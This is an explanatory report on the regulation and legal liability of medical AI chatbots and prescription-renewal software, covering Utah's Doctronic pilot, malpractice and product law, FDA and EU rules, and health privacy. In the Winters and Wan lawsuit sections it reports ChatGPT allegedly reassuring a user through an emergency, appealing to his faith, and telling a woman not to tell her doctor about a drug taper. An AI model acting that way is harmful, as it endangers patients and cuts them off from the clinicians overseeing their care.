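Renewing a stable prescription is easier than starting a treatment because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken it long enough to know whether it suits them. The software mainly has to check whether anything has changed, and it can refer uncertain cases to a clinician. But refusing a renewal can also cause serious harm by interrupting treatment.

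To start a treatment, the software must first find out what is wrong, which the chatbot failed to do for Ruth. It must then choose between drugs without knowing how the patient will respond. Utah has authorised another company, Nolla Health, to start treatment with software only for mild acne in adults, using creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Two physicians must approve each of its early prescriptions. They can switch to checking prescriptions afterwards only if they have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and it has not missed any of the conditions that rule a patient out. Doctronic's renewals would fail that agreement test on the 91% figure but pass on the 97% figure, so a regulator needs to define agreement before seeing the results.

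Good results in the first phase would justify less review for the same drugs and similar patients. They would not show that the software is safe without review, because a physician could still stop each bad renewal. The last phase, in which physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals, may also be a poor test of this. If the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, the sample would include one or fewer of them on average, and the reviewer might miss it. Reports from pharmacists and records of hospital admissions would probably reveal more.

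Success with renewals would also be weak evidence for the other tasks Doctronic is considering. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including GLP-1s for diabetes, and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that the software could eventually order tests and analyse the results. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis". But she warns that once people accept a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny. For each new drug group, 250 prescriptions must now be reviewed before the software can send renewals to pharmacies without a physician's prior approval. Ordering or interpreting tests would need a separate trial, with patients whose diagnosis the software doesn't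 already know.

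## Who answers for harm, and what regulators require

Every prescription renewal that Doctronic's software sends to a pharmacy in Utah carries a physician's name, so a patient harmed by one knows whom to blame. No clinician took responsibility for the answer Ruth got on Sunday evening. To get compensation for the damage to her heart, she would have to sue the chatbot's maker, and American courts have hardly begun to decide such cases.

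### One wrong answer from three sources

Injured patients in the United States can seek compensation mainly through malpractice claims against professionals or product liability claims against the makers or sellers of defective products. In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and thereby caused an injury. Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

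Suppose Ruth could have received the same wrong answer ("this is reflux, take an antacid") from a consumer chatbot, her clinic's chatbot, or a draft that a nurse approved.

Malpractice law is a poor fit when a consumer chatbot harms someone, because no clinician has taken that person on as a patient. Product liability fits better, but the injured person must first persuade the court that the answer came from a defective product. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopaedia to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass. A chatbot answers in words, like the book, but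 it also resembles a compass because people use it to decide what to do next.

An early ruling favours patients. A family sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and the judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling didn't establish that the company was liable.

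Ruth has a stronger claim over the clinic's chatbot, because she is the clinic's patient and it already owes her a duty of care. Employers are responsible for their employees' mistakes, but software is not an employee, so she would probably have to show that the clinic itself was careless, for example by buying the tool without testing it or failing to direct messages about chest pain to a nurse. She could also bring a product claim against the developer. The clinic would usually escape strict liability, since courts generally regard clinics as providing a service rather than selling a product.

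If a nurse approves the draft, the case becomes one of ordinary malpractice. The court would ask what a careful nurse would have done with Ruth's message and record, and relying on the draft would be a weak defence. The developer would argue that the nurse's approval caused the harm, and could cite a rule from drug cases that a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Ruth's lawyer could reply that one person's mistake rarely excuses another who should have expected it, and that Biro's experiment gave developers published evidence that reviewers miss errors.

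| Source of the answer | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Poor fit, because Ruth has no clinician | Possible against the developer, if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product |
| Clinic's chatbot | Possible against the clinic, for how it chose, set up or supervised the tool | Possible against the developer, on the same condition |
| Draft approved by a nurse | Strongest claim, against the nurse and the clinic | Possible, but the developer will blame the review |

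### Carelessness and cause

A patient can also sue a developer for negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10 million questions about heartburn a year. Asking first about effort, sweating and jaw pain would cost users $100,000 worth of their time and prevent two delayed diagnoses of heart attacks, each of which would cause $500,000 of harm. The burden is a tenth of the expected harm, so leaving out the question is negligent. If the question also sent 1,000 healthy people to hospital at $1,500 each, the burden would rise to $1.6 million and the developer could defend its choice. Courts rarely do this sum explicitly, but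 it shows why over-triage matters in law as well as in medicine.

Causation is harder to prove. A civil court asks whether the bad advice more likely than not caused the injury. If the advice multiplies the risk of an injury by R, then among injured people who received it, the share who would otherwise have escaped injury is

(R − 1) / R

which exceeds one half only if R is above 2. Suppose that 30 in 100 patients like Ruth have lasting heart damage even if they call an ambulance at once, and 50 in 100 do if they wait a day and a half. R is 1.67 and the share is 40%. The delay harmed 20 of the 50 injured patients, yet with only these figures all 50 would lose their cases. Ruth would need evidence about her own heart, such as tracings and blood tests that show when the muscle died. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, which avoids this all-or-nothing result.

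### What a disclaimer can do

After the bromide poisoning, OpenAI cited terms that rule out using its services for diagnosis or treatment. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI also told users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year, whichever was more.

Limits on liability in a chatbot's terms may not hold up when someone is physically injured. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital form that made patients give up the right to sue for negligence. A clinic that put the same condition in its chatbot's terms would probably lose for the same reason. It is less clear whether a court would treat a consumer chatbot as a similarly essential service. Courts also generally don't let sellers use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers.

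A disclaimer is more useful to a company as a warning. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which sets out one patient's case against OpenAI, quotes the label on ChatGPT as "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." and argues that this was far too little for people seeking medical advice. It also alleges that on 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health and suggested using it to understand test results. A court could reasonably ask how much weight to give a written prohibition when the company promotes a use very close to the one it prohibits.

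### Winters and Wan

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in July 2026. The following account comes from Tech Justice Law, which represents him. After years of seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms, Winters learned in 2024 that he had chronic prostatitis and an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine. At first he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, general questions about these conditions. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT told him when to seek care and advised him to see a healthcare provider.

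Over the following months he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and the disclaimers became rarer. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It advised him to rest in a recliner and suggested that his dizzy spells would not count as serious unless he had another eight to ten. He repeatedly asked whether it was certain that he didn't need a doctor. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, a doctor who treated him attributed the clots partly to his inactivity.

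If the account is accurate, the model missed an emergency and kept reassuring a worried man over many turns, both failures we would expect from this evidence. It also appealed to his faith, telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."

Winters claims strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Winters argues that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already ended conversations automatically over copyright. Google's SymptomAI, which was more accurate when instructed to interview people, may be a better example of a feasible safer design. But cutting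 off or questioning users has drawbacks, and OpenAI can argue that millions of people benefit from the answers.

His remaining claim relies on laws against practising medicine without a licence. When someone breaks a safety law, a California court can presume that they were negligent. He cites two provisions. One bars AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. The other is an older ban on unlicensed practice that applies to any "person", and a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question.

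Parts of the complaint also fit other cases better. Winters's lawyers object that GPT-4o encourages delusions in a mental health crisis, which is not what happened to him, and they seek damages under rules that apply to people who have died. They can correct these points. His saved conversations are much better evidence than the science they cite. The Mount Sinai figure for missed emergencies is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only four vignettes and on a model that OpenAI released after his injury.

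The second suit concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she learned she was losing her job and feared problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose. It allegedly wrote a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days, and later sped up that schedule. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives her starting dose as 400 milligrams a day.

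She had seizures as the dose fell. Her family alleges that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. WPXI reports that the New York Times examined logs in which she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She died on 12 February 2026.

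The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This can happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed, though uncontrolled seizures raise the risk considerably. So the family will have to show that the taper more likely than not contributed to her death, and that she would not have stopped the drug anyway. The 158 exchanges suggest that she was hesitating, which helps the family with the second point. Her parents filed the suit in a California state court on 27 October, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

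OpenAI gave its clearest public answer to this kind of claim in May, in response to a different suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes the case of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after ChatGPT allegedly recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Nelson had used an earlier version, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that the company keeps improving its responses with help from mental health professionals (Çıtak, 2026). Those improvements may protect future users, but they do not address the harm to people injured by an earlier version.

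The allegations in both suits are unproven, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused either injury. A California court has been handling similar cases against OpenAI together since February, according to Tech Justice Law's page on one of them. If the company settles, the main legal questions may remain unresolved for years.

### When software is a medical device

Device law can require evidence before anyone uses a product, whereas lawsuits come after an injury. In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from the company's claims and marketing, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the rules even if millions of people ask it about chest pain. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore warns users and also helps OpenAI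 argue that the product isn't a medical device, though the FDA could disregard the statement based on the rest of the marketing.

Congress has also excluded some health software, including tools for administration and general wellness. Another exclusion covers certain software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves, but it doesn't cover software that advises patients. A tool that suggests heartburn treatments to a doctor might therefore be excluded, while the same tool sold to Ruth for the same purpose would not be. The FDA often chooses not to enforce its requirements for low-risk software that does count as a device.

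The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none was for a mental health condition, Mondaq reported after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025. Sources disagree about whether any of them use generative AI, which produces new text or images. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The two sources may disagree only about whether such a hybrid counts as generative AI.

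### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

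The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides what the software does into four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Wrong advice about putting hydrocortisone on poison ivy would have less serious consequences than wrong advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

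The FDA has not placed specific consumer products on this grid, but its examples suggest where three would fall if it treated them as devices.

| Product | What it does | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google's visit-preparation agent | Mostly informs, by explaining the visit and suggesting questions | Usually limited, because the patient is about to see a clinician |
| Consumer chatbot answering Ruth | Directs an action, by recommending an antacid | Severe |
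| Doctronic's renewals | Acts under supervision now, and nearly alone once physicians check only 5% to 10% | From moderate for a statin to severe for a blood thinner |

A disclaimer alone could not move Ruth's chatbot to a lower level. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. The agency also recognises that a conversation can shift from information to instructions, as Winters says his did. It would count errors in both directions, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not be considered safe.

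The FDA suggests that software for patients may carry more risk than software for professionals. Its reason, reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is that patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. The Oxford trial supports this, but given Biro's experiment, the FDA would be wrong to assume that a professional reader makes a tool safe.

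### Testing, foundation models and agents

Before a product goes on sale, the FDA might assess it somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with standard tests followed by a check in realistic conditions. Innolitics's list includes tests of whether a device asks follow-up questions, settles on a diagnosis too early, or gives in to pressure for reassurance. These tests are much closer than exam questions to the failures in the Oxford study and in Weilnhammer's long conversations. The second stage could use past patients' messages, actors, or a trial, though the FDA would not demand a trial every time. Simulated patients predicted human results poorly in the Oxford study, so a regulator that accepted them for a consumer chatbot could misjudge how it would perform with real people.

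Many products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as wanting to evaluate the final product as patients would use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". But the maker of a health app may know little about the model inside it, and the model's developer can change it without the app maker's consent. The FDA therefore suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model's training, known failures and updates. App makers could refer to the file with permission, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Because filing would be voluntary, developers with poor results would probably have little reason to disclose them.

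The FDA asks how to judge agents, meaning software that plans several steps, uses tools or takes actions. Some of these systems, such as those that only coordinate appointments, may not be medical devices. Innolitics reports that tests of the others could cover whether an agent detects when a tool has failed and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. According to the same document, the FDA would evaluate the final product, which gives developers a reason to test whole teams of agents together.

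The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which may be the suggestion with the largest practical effect. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024, argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version, while monitoring can follow every update. That is a good answer to the problem of models changing before a trial's results appear. But monitoring protects patients only if somebody learns what happened to them, and the maker of a consumer chatbot usually doesn't know whether a user went to hospital. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices, and that some of its monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

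### Doctors, developers and the Chamber of Commerce

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies by the 19 October deadline.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is convincing for errors that a clinician has no way to detect, such as those caused by an update that made the model worse, but less convincing for errors that a nurse could have caught by reading the patient's record. The groups also have an interest in the outcome, because their members may bear any liability that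 the companies don't accept.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include both device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes in principle but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It asks for worked examples and objective criteria so that similar products are treated alike. It also wants requirements to rise gradually, because sharp boundaries encourage companies to design around them.

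It also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, but the FDA's grid already makes it. Dropping the presumption would most benefit tools that fall between these two, such as a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to try an antacid and see how they feel.

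Both sides could get much of what they want if the FDA made developers responsible for the finished product and clinics responsible for how they use it. But under this framework, nobody can carry out the developer's responsibilities for ChatGPT until the FDA decides that some of ChatGPT's health functions are devices. Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle that question.

### State laws

States regulate medicine and professional licences, so they have acted on narrower problems without waiting for the FDA. Under a California law in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose it and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Ruth's clinic would have to label its chatbot's messages but not the nurse's reply about diet. The exemption depends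 on careful review, but a hurried nurse could satisfy it with one click.

The California licensing law that Winters cites bars developers from using terms in an AI product or its advertising that imply that the product holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. A company can comply with this law even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. The state lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but software may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits how their makers use personal data and advertising.

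Bans of this kind could exclude the wrong products. Therabot reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, but a company that marketed it as therapy without a therapist would probably break the Illinois law. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't marketed as therapy may fall outside the law, even if it has much the same conversations. A rule based on evidence could allow Therabot and still set requirements for general-purpose chatbots.

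These laws mostly don't settle who pays an injured patient. Utah has the most immediate reason to decide. Its agreement with Doctronic waived licensing rules, but a patient harmed by a prescription renewal would still need to know whether to sue the company, the physician named on the prescription, or both. The state has a draft liability bill dated November 2026. A legislature could make the developer pay for any harm, so patients wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but this might keep small companies out. It could instead protect developers who follow approved safeguards, but then some injured patients would receive nothing.

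### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so it has the same gap for general-purpose chatbots. But software that counts as a device and informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body. Devices that need this assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements on data, risk management and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

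The EU is about to move ahead of the United States on liability. A new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely and the technical complexity of the case would make it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove.

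Even so, wrong information could still fall outside product liability, as it did in the mushroom book case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court ruled that the wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could therefore argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. Because a chatbot's function is to produce information, accepting that argument would defeat much of the purpose of extending the directive to AI.

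The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, considers a general-purpose model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a company adapts or markets for a medical purpose probably is one. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Britain's 1987 product liability law covers "goods", and it is unclear whether that includes software used online. A British patient with Ruth's complaint might therefore have a weaker product claim than a French one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health outside both markets, but people there can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

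### Health chats outside privacy law

HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't cover health information held by anyone else. HIPAA protects Ruth's Monday interview with the clinic's assistant, because both the clinic and its software supplier must follow the law. It doesn't protect her Sunday conversation with the consumer chatbot, although she described the same chest pain. If she uploads her clinic record to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not the chatbot company's.

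Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and many health apps must tell users about data breaches. Washington State requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing health data beyond what they need to provide a requested service, and lets people sue over violations. In most states, users depend largely on the company's terms, which the company can change.

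When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in the dedicated health space. OpenAI may still train on ordinary consumer chats unless the user turns this off in the settings. Most of the early testers' health conversations were ordinary chats, so the January promise didn't cover them. ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, which makes it harder for users to know which rules apply. Users would be wise to check the training setting before connecting their records.

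Conversations with a chatbot also lack the legal privilege that protects many conversations with a doctor, so a court can order a company or a user to hand them over. The logs could reveal someone's health information in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. They can also help an injured patient prove what the chatbot wrote, as they may for Wan's parents.
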